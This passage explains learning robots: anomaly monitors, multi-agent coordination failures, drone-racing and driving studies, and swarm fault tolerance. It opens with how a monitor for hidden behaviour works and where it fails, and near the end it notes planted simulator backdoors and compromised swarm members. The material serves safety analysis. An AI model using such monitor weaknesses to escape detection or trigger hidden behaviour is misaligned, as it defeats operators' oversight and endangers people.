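A monitor can compare what the robot is doing with records of normal operation and raise an alarm when the two differ. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, developed such a monitor to catch hidden behaviour, and the same approach could flag some unfamiliar situations. At each step it calculates

D = ½ Σₖ ( (pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ )²

where pₖ is the probability that the policy now gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. For example, if an action normally has a probability of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.50 is four standard deviations and adds 8 to the score.

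Yu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from clean runs, so about 5 percent of normal steps trigger a false alarm. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, that is two or three false alarms every second. To avoid acting on them, the monitor intervenes only after several alarms in a row. If it waits for five and the false alarms are independent, it will intervene wrongly about once every 19 hours. In practice, unusual moments tend to cluster, so wrong interventions would be more frequent. Waiting for five alarms also takes a tenth of a second, during which the policy remains in control.

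When the monitor intervenes, it can replace the policy's action with the typical action at the same step in clean runs. This suits a game that unfolds similarly each time, but after 400 steps a robot may be somewhere quite different from where it was in the clean runs, and the typical action could be dangerous there. The formula above also assumes a fixed list of actions, whereas most robot policies output continuous commands.

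The clean runs used to calibrate a monitor have to resemble normal use. A monitor calibrated in simulation might raise alarms constantly on the physical robot because the sensor noise is different. Calibrating on the robot avoids this, but the recordings cover only the floors, loads and temperatures on the days they were made. As the joints wear, normal behaviour drifts away from the baseline, and engineers have to decide whether to update it. Automatic updates may gradually make a developing fault part of the baseline, so that the monitor no longer detects it.

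Another approach is to train several policies or models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. This fails if they all learned the same mistake from the same simulator. Monitors can also miss an unusual situation if each reading is normal on its own. For example, a humanoid hanging from a crane may have normal joint angles and tilt, and its feet are off the ground, as they briefly are when it runs. Only the combination of readings, or how long it lasts, is unusual.

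For a hazard engineers already know about, a simple rule is more dependable than a statistical monitor. If REK's account is accurate, a check that the feet were carrying the robot's weight before the policy could start would have prevented the July incident. Statistical monitors are more useful for hazards nobody has listed, but an alarm does not determine what the robot should do next. Cutting the power is reasonable for a humanoid hanging from a secure crane, but one walking down a staircase would fall.

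## Several learning robots in one space

A policy can also encounter unfamiliar situations because the robots around it behave differently from the ones it trained with, even if the simulator's physics are perfect.

### Two robots at a doorway

The standard model of several robots acting in one space is the Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each robot, a set of actions and a separate reward. The next state depends on all the robots' actions together, through the probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Robot i's expected return is

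Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ ]

where πᵢ is its own policy and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the others. A robot therefore has no single best policy, only a best policy for a given set of companions.

Suppose robots A and B reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides at the same time, and each must either go or wait. The table gives invented rewards, with A's first in each cell. A robot that waits for the other to pass loses 1 point for the delay.

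| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −20, −20 | 10, 9 |
| A waits | 9, 10 | 0, 0 |

If B goes with probability q, going is worth 10 − 30q to A and waiting is worth 9q. Going is therefore better for A when q is below about 0.26, and waiting is better above that.

To A, B is part of the environment. The probability that A's action a leads to state s′ is an average over B's possible actions b:

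P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Each time B learns, π_B changes and so does P_A, even though the doorway stays the same. This is called non-stationarity. Watkins's proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies, because it assumes fixed probabilities. A's earlier experience may also reflect a policy that B no longer follows.

Suppose both robots start by going half the time. Going is then worth −5 points and waiting 4.5, so both learn to wait more often. Collisions become rarer, which makes going attractive again. Now suppose A's probability of going has dropped, by chance, to 0.28 and B's to 0.24. A earns more by going (2.8 points against 2.2), while B earns more by waiting (2.5 against 1.6). Each update widens the difference, until A always goes and B always waits. With different random numbers, B could have ended up always going and A always waiting.

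### Why a flawless pair can fail with copies

After this training, A and B pass through the doorway every time. If an engineer then installs A's policy on both robots, they collide every time. If both robots run B's policy, they wait for each other indefinitely. The engineer could not predict either failure from the training record, because by the end of training A met only a robot that waits and B met only a robot that goes.

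In a fleet where half the robots carry A's policy and half carry B's, about a quarter of the encounters at the doorway end in a collision and another quarter in a standoff. The average reward per robot falls from 9.5 to −0.25. This failure is called overfitting to partners. Researchers detect it with cross-play, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines as the average score when agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm work together. Existing methods score well on this test in the card game Hanabi. They either score low or are hard to apply on two newer benchmarks, according to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026).

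Engineers often train one policy for all the robots to share, which removes the separate roles but doesn't solve the problem. If the two robots observe the same thing, the shared policy gives both the same probability of going. The best probability is about 24 percent. The robots then pass at the first attempt 37 percent of the time, both wait 57 percent of the time and collide 6 percent of the time, for an average reward of 2.3. They can do better only if they observe some difference that breaks the tie, such as their headings, which would allow the rule "the robot heading north goes first".

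When robots share a policy, the different roles they take on in simulation can be unreliable on real robots. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a task in which robots with a shared policy reached their goals in simulation by taking on different roles. When physical robots attempted the task, small imperfections made them keep switching roles, and they changed places several times near the centre. Only 5 of the 10 physical runs finished within 60 seconds.

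*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that robots need signals a new partner can work out independently, because a robot trained in one run won't understand conventions learned in another. Its method uses what each agent is paying attention to as the signal, and outperformed competing methods in three simulated tasks.

### What a central critic can and cannot fix

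Robots only partly observe their surroundings, so A may not detect B until both are almost in the doorway. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) model this as a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which each robot receives its own limited observation instead of the full state.

Limited observations make learning noisier. If A collides with a robot it could not see, the low return may count against an action that was reasonable at the time. A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic (the network that estimates the value function) receives information about every robot, which a simulator can easily supply. The critic can predict a low return as soon as B speeds towards the doorway behind the wall, so the update penalises A's latest action less. After training,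 engineers discard the critic, and each robot acts on its own observations.

A central critic does not always improve performance. *JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms on eight tasks for small wheeled robots. In simulation, a version of PPO with a central critic made no deliveries in a warehouse task, while a version in which each robot learned independently averaged 1.7 deliveries. The independent version also did better at foraging and chasing prey. Jain and colleagues suggest that the central critic added little because the robots could usually see their neighbours.

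A central critic also does not reduce overfitting to partners, because A and B still learn only from each other, however much information the critic receives.

### The drone-racing study

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind ran the most thorough physical test of this problem. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they raced up to four 220-gram drones around a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. Each gate is 1.5 metres wide, so the first one poses much the same problem as the doorway. Each policy receives its own drone's motion, the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every opponent, and sets the drone's thrust and rate of rotation fifty times a second.

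The reward at each step has four terms:

r = progress − rotation − proximity + rank

The progress term gives a drone 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the next gate, or about 0.3 points per step at about 15 metres per second, the average speed of the best policies. The rotation term penalises fast turning. The rank term gives 0.01 points per step to the leader and 0.0025 to the last of four drones, so rank affects the reward far less than speed does.

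The proximity penalty applies when the nearest opponent is less than 20 centimetres away:

(0.01v + 1) · exp( −7(d − 0.1)/0.1 )

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. At 15 metres per second, the penalty is about 0.03 points at a distance of 15 centimetres, a small fraction of the progress reward. At 11 centimetres it is about 0.57, nearly twice the progress reward. The policy can therefore race very close to an opponent at little cost, as long as the drones do not quite touch.

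A collision subtracts about 1 point from a drone's reward, plus a small amount that rises with speed. In simulation, it also ends the drone's race nine times out of ten. With the study's discount factor of 0.985, losing all further progress lowers the return by about 20 points, far more than the explicit penalty. But a policy learns to avoid other drones this way only if other drones are present during training.

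The researchers compared four main ways of training. In the first, a drone trained alone. In the second, four drones with separate policies learned together, like A and B at the doorway. In the third, called fictitious self-play, a policy trained against past copies of itself.

The fourth was league training, in which the learner faced its own past copies 75 percent of the time and a fixed pool of 20 other policies the rest of the time. Four of the 20 had trained alone and flew as though no other drones were there. The other 16 were saved at various stages of training from four drones that had learned together. The learner faced its recent copies more often, and the newest of the 55 was about 37 times as likely to appear as the oldest. The old copies remained in use so that the learner would still be able to handle weaker opponents.

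Training in the league took about 27 hours on one graphics card, excluding the time to train the pool. At first the opponents were invisible and the learner could fly through them, which let it learn to fly the course before it had to avoid anyone. The simulator also included downwash, the turbulent air beneath a drone. In a separate test, one drone circled half a metre below another. A policy trained with downwash accelerated out of the disturbed air, while one trained without it struggled to hold its altitude.

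### What the simulated races measured

The team ran 64,000 simulated races between four drones, with 1,000 combinations of policies and 64 starting arrangements for each. They also raced four copies of the same policy against each other. The table gives the average lap time in the mixed races and the result in the races between copies.

| Training | Average lap, mixed races | Four copies of one policy |
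|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Four learners together | 5.02 s | about 60% of the race completed |
| Own past copies | 5.06 s | about 90% completed |
| League | 4.96 s | about 90% completed |

In drone racing, copies of a policy that ignores opponents usually reach the first gate together because they choose the same line to it. Drones that had trained together avoided each other almost perfectly because each had learned a different line. When a policy raced copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60 percent because they all tried to take the same line.

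Training on past copies and league training did equally well when four copies of the same policy raced each other. In the mixed races, league policies had the highest completion of any method, while policies trained on past copies completed about 80 percent. The league policies also coped better with crowding. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, they completed 56 percent of the race on average. Their crash rate, averaged over races with one to eight drones, was 23.3 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for policies trained alone.

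The mixed races probably favoured the league policies, because many of their opponents were trained with the same methods as the pool. The test included some new opponents, but no policies from other laboratories and no simulated humans. When the team replaced the part of the network that handles a varying number of opponents with a plain list of their positions, performance fell below that of policies trained alone.

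The policies that ignored opponents won the most races despite their many crashes, so the best policy depends on how the races are scored. Suppose policy X wins 40 percent of its races and crashes in the rest, while policy Y wins 25 percent, finishes lower in 55 percent and crashes in 20 percent. If only wins count, X is better. With three points for a win and one for any other finish, Y averages 1.3 points per race and X averages 1.2. If each crash also loses a point, Y averages 1.1 and X averages 0.6. A warehouse operator would probably penalize crashes much more heavily.

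A different reward can also produce skilful racing. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, gave two drones 50 points for completing a lap first, 10 for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing one while behind. The direct penalty for a terminal crash was only 2 points. The drones learned to overtake and block without a reward for either, and their policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress. The team kept only the higher-scoring policy of each pair, which also worked to some degree against opponents it had not trained with.

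### The real races

Geles and colleagues then flew the league policy on physical drones without further training. In nine races it faced one human, Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. Completion in the table is the average share of 21 gates that a drone passed before crashing, so 90.9 percent is not the share of drones that finished.

| Drones in the race | Races | League policy | Schaepper |
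|---|---|---|---|
| Two autonomous | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three autonomous | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four autonomous | 3 | 90.9% | – |
| One autonomous and Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.3% |
| Three autonomous and Schaepper | 4 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

The study counts each drone in a race as a separate trial, so its 12 trials with four autonomous drones come from only three races. Five races without a failure are also weak evidence of safety, since a policy with a 45 percent chance of crashing in each race would complete all five about one time in twenty. The physical races did not include policies trained alone, so the evidence that league training reduces crashes comes from simulation.

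An autonomous drone and Schaepper's drone touched once in the one-on-one races. The league policy beat him in every race except one, in which two autonomous drones collided and he came second.

Schaepper completed all ten of his solo trials, and his best flying lap of 5.19 seconds was close to the policy's 5.10. Geles and colleagues conclude that competition made him take more risks, while the policy kept the same margins whether it was ahead or behind. Schaepper agreed that falling behind makes pilots take riskier lines. But he also found it hard to anticipate opponents in a tight pack, and he saw the race only through his drone's camera. The policy received every drone's position and velocity from a motion-capture system with 42 cameras around the arena. Because there was only one pilot, and he and the policy had such different information, the races can't separate the effects of his risk-taking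 from those of his limited view.

The policy also depends on motion capture, which limits where it could work. A drone relying on its own camera cannot see an opponent behind it. During training, the team added noise to the measurements and sometimes hid opponents, but they left vision-based racing to future work.

### Does diverse training make constraints unnecessary?

Geles and colleagues conclude that robots will learn to coexist safely through "the rigorous demands of multi-agent interaction" rather than through isolated safety constraints. Their experiments support the first part of this claim, that robots learn safety through interaction. Policies trained without other drones crashed far more often, and training against varied opponents prepared a policy for crowded races better than training against its own past copies.

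They did not test the second half, because none of the policies they compared used a hard constraint, such as a program that overrides a command about to cause a collision. Their reward also penalises close approaches and collisions. When they increased the weight on the speed-dependent part of those penalties, the drones flew more slowly and completed more of the race, so part of the safety came from a rule the designers wrote.

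Jain and colleagues ran all their experiments with a constraint, a barrier function that adjusts commands to keep robots apart. They recorded no collisions in 160 runs on physical robots, but some algorithms still failed at their tasks. One made no deliveries in any of its physical warehouse runs, and two did not drop off a single shelf in another task. There were no runs without the barrier function, so we can't tell how many collisions it prevented. The collision results also may not apply to a drone flying at 22 metres per second, which can't stop almost at once as a small wheeled robot can. Still, the results suggest that constraints and training solve different problems. Two copies of B, for example, would block the doorway even with a perfect collision filter.

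### Strangers on the road

Driving is a harder test of diverse training, because the other drivers are mostly human and already have conventions. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia. They varied the reward between cars, so that some prioritized avoiding collisions above all else and others largely ignored collisions.

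The researchers then built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. When they hid the line that tells the side-road car to yield, the outcome changed in only one scene. The policy received no reward for respecting that line, so it had developed its own convention. This works when both cars run the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

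The policy also got stuck in 17 percent of scenarios on an outside benchmark. In some of these, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another approached. Both cars braked, and then neither moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues say one of the policy's weaknesses is that it relies too much on other drivers to cooperate.

Their training data also show that a careful driver can do little alone to prevent collisions. Cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49 percent of collisions, although fewer than a fifth of all pairs included such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference.

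A small amount of human data can help a policy trained by self-play fit in with human drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0 percent of scenarios when driving with copies of itself. With recorded human traffic, it collided in 2.7 percent of scenarios and was at fault in 2.1 percent of scenarios. They then trained a second policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the self-play policy for giving a low probability to actions that were likely under the imitation policy. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7 percent, but the share of scenarios in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, so the test shows how well it fits in with human habits but not how people would respond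 to it.

Human data may also prevent overfitting to partners. Wang and colleagues started with a policy that imitated drivers in one city and adapted it to another by self-play, with a similar penalty for departing from the original. They repeated the training five times and tested policies from different runs together. In their most successful version for Boston, cars reached their goals 88.5 percent of the time with partners from their own run and 88.2 percent with partners from other runs. A likely reason is that every run began with the same human conventions, so there was little to gain from new ones. In the doorway example, this would be like starting both robots with the rule that the one heading north goes first.

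Other recent work gives mixed support to diverse training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with a wider range of partners often fails to make agents reliable with unfamiliar ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the surroundings as well as the partners. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play had no consistent advantage over training one car among recorded and rule-based traffic, even though the self-play policies received twice as many updates. That traffic was also varied, so the result doesn't count against diversity, but it suggests that the other cars don't need to be learning.

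### Simulated teams and real ones

Simulation results need particular caution when several robots interact, because small errors can change how each robot responds to the others. In Jain and colleagues' predator-prey task, a team of robots tries to tag a more agile one that follows a fixed rule. One algorithm averaged 4.4 tags in simulation and 1.4 on real robots, while another averaged 0.4 in simulation and 3.6 on real robots. Each average comes from only five runs, but the researchers also saw small differences in position send the prey in another direction, after which the runs had little in common. Adding random noise to the robots' actions during training reduced the gap between simulation and real robots.

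It is hard to predict from simulated robot football how real robot teams would behave. Taourirte and Mia (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer...*, raised the average number of goals in four-a-side matches from 4.32 to 5.93. Part of the gain came from having each player respond to the average behaviour of the others instead of tracking each one. The matches were all simulated, and goals do not measure whether real robots would avoid knocking each other over.

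### Deadlock in warehouses

Two copies of B at the doorway are in deadlock, meaning each robot is waiting for another to move and none can. Four warehouse robots can deadlock at a crossing if each occupies the space the next one needs. Deadlock requires four conditions: a space holds only one robot, a robot keeps its space while it waits for the next, nothing can force it out, and the chain of waiting robots forms a loop. Removing any one condition prevents deadlock. One-way aisles, for example, can prevent the loop but lengthen some journeys.

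*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared learned policies with conventional rules in simulated warehouses. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, especially with centralised training and decentralised execution. In simpler layouts, or where the robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computation.

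Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem of several learners by using a single learning program, which ranks the robots for a conventional planner. According to MIT News, the program gives priority to robots that are about to get stuck. In simulation, they found that the method also worked with different numbers of robots and warehouse layouts. The robots follow one set of priorities, so two of them cannot both have the right to go first. But the program can only give priorities to robots it controls, so it cannot decide who goes first when one of them meets a person on foot or a robot from another supplier.

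## Learned behaviour in swarms and how it fails

A swarm may contain dozens or thousands of mostly interchangeable robots. Two robots at a doorway can learn separate roles, but this is harder in a swarm, because 100 robots form 4,950 pairs and robots may join, leave or break down during a mission. Engineers therefore usually give every robot the same policy and design its inputs to work with any number of neighbours. This makes it practical to train large groups, but it puts any flaw in the policy into every robot.

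### One policy and a summary of the neighbours

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (Hüttenrauch, Šošić and Neumann, 2019) defines one prototype robot with its own observations, actions and policy, then places N copies of it in a shared environment. The reward depends on how the whole group performs. In the more realistic version, each copy observes only neighbours within a certain distance.

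An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, but a robot in a swarm can have any number of neighbours, and they have no natural order. If the robot records five numbers for each neighbour (distance, bearing, heading and two for relative velocity), 19 neighbours produce 95 inputs and 99 produce 495. Reordering the list can also change the network's output, even though the situation is the same. Ten neighbours can be listed in about 3.6 million orders, and the network would have to learn to treat them all alike.

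Hüttenrauch and colleagues replace the list with an average, called a mean embedding:

μᵢ = (1/|Oᵢ|) Σⱼ φ(oᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is robot i's observation of neighbour j, Oᵢ is the set of these observations, and φ converts each one into a fixed number of features. The average has the same length for 5 neighbours as for 500 and does not depend on their order.

The choice of φ determines what the average preserves. If φ returned only the distance, neighbours at 1 and 5 metres would give the same average as two neighbours at 3 metres, although only the first case has a robot dangerously close. If φ instead sorted each neighbour into one of three distance bands (under 2 metres, 2 to 4, and over 4), the first case would average to (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the second to (0, 1, 0). In the version that worked best, φ is a small neural network that learns its features along with the policy.

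A mean embedding does not record the number of neighbours. One robot at 1 metre and ten robots at 1 metre produce the same embedding, so a policy that needs the count has to receive it separately. In one test, Hüttenrauch and colleagues had each robot transmit how many neighbours it could detect, which helps the others estimate where the centre of the swarm is. This improved performance in a task where 20 simulated robots had to meet.

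When every robot could observe all the others, policies trained with 20 robots also worked with 100. When robots could observe only those within a limited range, performance fell in a swarm of 10 because they were less likely to detect each other. A policy that accepts any number of neighbours may therefore perform poorly with a number it was not trained on.

### The mean-field approximation

A similar average can simplify the value function. Sharing a policy does not remove non-stationarity, since each update changes all the neighbours at once. A central critic can help, but its input grows with the swarm. With five possible actions, encoding the actions of 100 robots takes 500 numbers. The mean-field approximation, which Yang and colleagues brought to deep multi-agent learning in 2018, replaces the neighbours' separate actions with their average:

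Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) ≈ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, āᵢ), where āᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σₖ aₖ

The sum runs over robot i's Nᵢ neighbours. The actions now take ten numbers to represent, five for the robot's own action and five for the share of neighbours choosing each action. Taourirte and Mia used the same idea for their simulated football players.

The approximation assumes that each neighbour affects the robot separately, so Qᵢ is an average of pairwise effects q(aᵢ, aₖ). Each neighbour's action equals the average plus a deviation, aₖ = āᵢ + δₖ. The deviations sum to zero, so their first-order effects cancel and the remaining error depends mainly on their squares. This error is small when the neighbours behave alike or when q is nearly linear in the neighbour's action.

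The error from averaging neighbours can be large when one behaves very differently from the rest. Suppose the danger from a neighbour is the square of its speed. If ten neighbours all move at 1 metre per second, the average danger is 1. If nine stand still and one moves at 10 metres per second, the average danger is 10, but the approximation still gives 1 because it squares the average speed, which hasn't changed. Hüttenrauch and colleagues note that the 2018 tests used a battle game and two abstract problems, so the tests do not show how often this error matters for robots.

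### Working out which robot helped

If a swarm pushes a load, the natural reward is how far the load moves. Giving every robot that reward creates the problem of credit assignment. A robot that does nothing earns as much as one that pushes, and a robot that pushes well may still get a low reward because of what the others did.

A counterfactual reward estimates each robot's own contribution:

rᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

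where G is the group's performance over one step and G₋ᵢ is its estimated performance without robot i. Suppose a swarm turns a rod by 3.0 degrees in one step. A simulation of the same step without robot A gives 2.8 degrees, so A earns 0.2. Without robot B it gives 3.1, because B was pushing the wrong way, so B loses 0.1. A shared reward would have given both of them 3.0.

*Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on physical robots, each a glass-like sphere 6 micrometres across with a carbon cap on one side. A laser heats the cap, which changes the surrounding liquid and pushes the sphere. The apparatus can steer up to 200 robots separately. The robots move at about a tenth of their diameter per second, hardly faster than the random jostling of the liquid, and they tend to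 stick together when they touch.

For the first task, each robot received ten numbers. Five showed how crowded each of five sectors in front of it was with other robots, and five showed the same for the rod. Every ten seconds it moved forward, turned left, turned right or stayed put. A central computer tracked the robots and ran the policy, but gave each robot only its own local inputs.

In the main training experiment, 30 to 35 robots learned to spin a rod 100 micrometres long. They moved at random at first and had learned to approach the rod after about ten episodes. From about the twentieth episode, they began pushing its ends in opposite directions. They learned entirely on the physical hardware, with a simulation used only to estimate G₋ᵢ.

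A second task, moving the rod to a target position and angle, took too long to learn on the real robots, so Heuthe and colleagues trained the policy for it in simulation. The policy then succeeded in more than 90 percent of physical trials. Further training on the real robots did not improve it.

In simulation, robots learned faster and ended up performing better with counterfactual rewards than with a shared reward. Counterfactual rewards also did better than one hand-designed reward based on the torque each robot applied, though another hand-designed reward might have done better.

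The method requires a model of the swarm, but only for a single step, so the model can be rough. The method can also undervalue spare capacity. If two robots hold a door open and either could do it alone, the door stays open when one is removed, so both earn zero. A designer who wants backups would have to reward them explicitly.

### Learned, evolved and hand-written rules

For some swarm tasks, engineers already know a good rule. To make robots meet, each one can move according to

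ẋᵢ = −Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where xᵢ is its position, ẋᵢ is its velocity and the sum runs over its neighbours. Hüttenrauch and colleagues compared a version of this rule with their learned policies. The learned policies brought the robots together faster and earned more reward, but left a small distance between them, while the rule eventually reduced the distance to zero. The simulated robots also had more complicated dynamics than the rule assumes, which favoured learning. An engineer who needs a precise final formation might still choose the rule.

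Evolution is another way to find a rule. An evolutionary algorithm tries many settings of a neural network, keeps those whose swarms score best, and generates new settings near them. It scores complete runs, so it does not need to identify which action earned the reward. Working entirely in simulation, Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, started with a navigation policy for one robot and used evolution to adapt it to a swarm. The better of their two algorithms produced swarms that visited 36 percent more regions than the other's. These swarms used only cameras, but they explored about as well as swarms with distance sensors and used 31 percent less energy on average.

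Wilkerson (2026) argues in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore—exploit equilibrium allocation* that some swarms need no learner. Wilkerson simulated 200 robots searching for patches of a shared resource. At the Nash equilibrium, the number of robots at each patch is proportional to the patch's richness.

Wilkerson's robots search with short moves and occasional long ones. A robot that finds something becomes active, and a neighbour joins in if at least 18 percent of the robots around it are active. With five neighbours, one active robot is enough (20 percent), but with ten neighbours it takes two. The threshold makes recruitment harder as a patch becomes crowded, so some robots leave to search elsewhere, although the rule doesn't measure how much a robot collects.

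Wilkerson compared this swarm's rule with four kinds of policy trained by PPO. The rule distributed the robots roughly in proportion to the resource, while the learned policies sent too few to the richest patches. The rule collected as much as the best learned policy where the resource was clustered, but the learned policy collected about 50 percent more where it was scarce. The rule did not reach the exact equilibrium, so some robots could still have gained by moving, and it did not transfer to tasks with a different reward structure.

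Wilkerson suggests that a swarm with a hand-written rule can start work immediately instead of spending its energy on learning. This is an advantage over robots that learn in the field, but robots running a policy that was trained in a simulator and then frozen don't spend energy on learning either. A stronger reason to use a hand-written rule is that engineers can read it and predict when it will recruit too many or too few robots. The case for learning is stronger in tasks like rod-pushing, where the collisions are too complicated to derive a good rule from.

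### Group behaviour that the reward does not mention

Even a simple reward can produce group behaviour that its designer did not specify. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, trained simulated predators and prey. A predator gained 1 point for touching a prey, and the prey lost 1. Both also received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. The prey received no reward for staying together, yet they formed a herd.

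To find out why, the team developed the Agent Response Map. They freeze the simulation and place a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at each point of the arena in turn. They then colour each point according to the action the policy would take there, which for prey is how sharply to turn.

The maps showed that the policy changed abruptly along the lines where two predators are equally close, which are the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram. The policy turned prey in opposite directions on either side of a line. The prey gathered on these lines and followed the lines when the predators moved.

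A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen without any attraction between prey. Predators sit at 0 and 10 metres on a line, and each prey moves away from the nearer one. A prey at 4 metres moves right and a prey at 6 metres moves left, so they meet at 5 metres without needing to detect each other.

In real swarms, a sensible rule for avoiding one hazard could create another. For example, delivery drones trained only to keep away from crewed aircraft might crowd onto the line midway between two aircraft, where the drones could hit each other. A designer checking the reward would find a correct penalty for approaching an aircraft and nothing that encouraged crowding.

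Heuthe and colleagues rewarded their microrobots for rotating the rod quickly in either direction. Some training runs produced swarms that always turned it clockwise, and others produced swarms that always turned it anticlockwise. If an engineer combined one swarm of each kind, they would probably work against each other, much like two copies of the policy that always goes first at the doorway.

An Agent Response Map can reveal a pattern like this before deployment, but someone has to recognise it. Each map covers only one arrangement of the other robots, and a larger swarm with obstacles would have far more arrangements to check. Mi and colleagues tested several speeds and both open and walled arenas, all in simulation. The maps are most useful for explaining behaviour that engineers have already noticed.

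### A faulty or compromised member

Designers often expect a swarm to tolerate faults because no single robot is essential. Tests on the microrobots support this for one kind of fault. After training, Heuthe and colleagues replaced some of the physical robots' actions with random ones, choosing different robots at each step. Performance hardly changed when up to 20 percent of the actions were random. At 50 percent, the rod turned at about 30 percent of its normal speed, and at 70 percent the swarm could no longer do the task.

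These faults were brief, random and independent, so they tended to cancel out. The robots also did not communicate, so a faulty one could affect the others only by where it was and what it touched. The test does not show what would happen if one robot were consistently wrong or sent false information.

Under the meeting rule, one such robot can determine where the whole swarm ends up. If all the robots work and stay connected through their neighbours, they meet at the average of their starting positions. If one of 20 robots is stuck because its motor is broken, the other 19 keep moving until they reach it. An attacker who controlled one robot could lead the rest anywhere by moving it slowly.

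False messages can have a larger effect because they do not have to be physically plausible. If a robot averages the reported positions of ten neighbours, one report that is wrong by 500 metres shifts the average by 50 metres. A learned mean embedding may limit this shift, but the averaging formula does not guarantee it. Under Wilkerson's rule, a robot whose faulty sensor always registers a find would recruit every neighbour with five or fewer robots around it. Those neighbours would then count as active and could recruit others.

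One remedy is to use the median of the reports, which a single extreme value barely changes. Robots can also reject reports that conflict with their own sensor readings. But both methods may discard the most valuable report, such as the one from the only drone that has found a survivor. Requiring a second robot to confirm the find reduces this problem, though it takes extra time and fails if an attacker controls both robots.

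A learned policy has an additional weakness if it was trained only alongside healthy copies of itself, because a faulty neighbour is then a distribution shift. Engineers can extend domain randomisation to include faulty robots, though its usual limits still apply.

### Identical robots fail together

Adding spare robots protects a swarm only if the robots fail for different reasons. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1 percent chance of failing during a mission, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them fail is

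C(100, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k robots from 100. Adding this up for ten or more failures gives about 1 in 13 million. Now suppose the robots never fail on their own, but all carry a policy with a flaw that some condition triggers in 1 percent of missions. All 100 then fail together once in every 100 missions. This is a common-mode failure.

| Cause of failures | Average robots lost per mission | Chance of losing ten or more |
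|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | about 1 in 13 million |
| One shared flaw | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% of each robot's risk independent, 1% shared | 1 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The average loss is the same in every row, so an operator who records only the average could not tell these swarms apart. Even a small shared risk accounts for most of the chance of a large loss. Adding 50 spare robots would not help against a shared flaw, because they would fail too.

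Robots in a swarm can have the same flaw because they share a policy, use the same type of battery, received the same software update or were trained in the same faulty simulator. Hidden behaviour like that planted by Rathbun and colleagues through a tampered simulator would also be present in every copy of the policy, and a cue that all the robots could detect would trigger it in all of them at once.

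Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, argues that a swarm whose robots all follow the same strategy may suit a narrow range of conditions and be brittle outside it. Hunt proposes varying the robots deliberately, so that some accept more risk, for example, while others explore more or stay closer to their neighbours. The paper includes no experiments on this design.

Hunt suggests that one neural network could produce all these temperaments by taking a setting such as "boldness = 0.2" as an extra input. Giving robots different settings might prevent them all from entering the same dangerous area. It would not help if the network misclassified a glass wall as open space, because bold and cautious robots would make the same error.

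Using separately trained policies makes losing the whole swarm less likely but losing at least half of it more likely. Suppose half the robots in a swarm of 100 carry one policy and half another, and each policy has its own flaw that independently disables its robots in 1 percent of missions. The chance of losing all 100 falls from 1 in 100 with a single policy to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. This is better for a mission that needs 40 robots and worse for one that needs 60. The two policies may also coordinate badly, and their flaws will not be independent if both were trained in the same simulator.

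### The Sydney drone show

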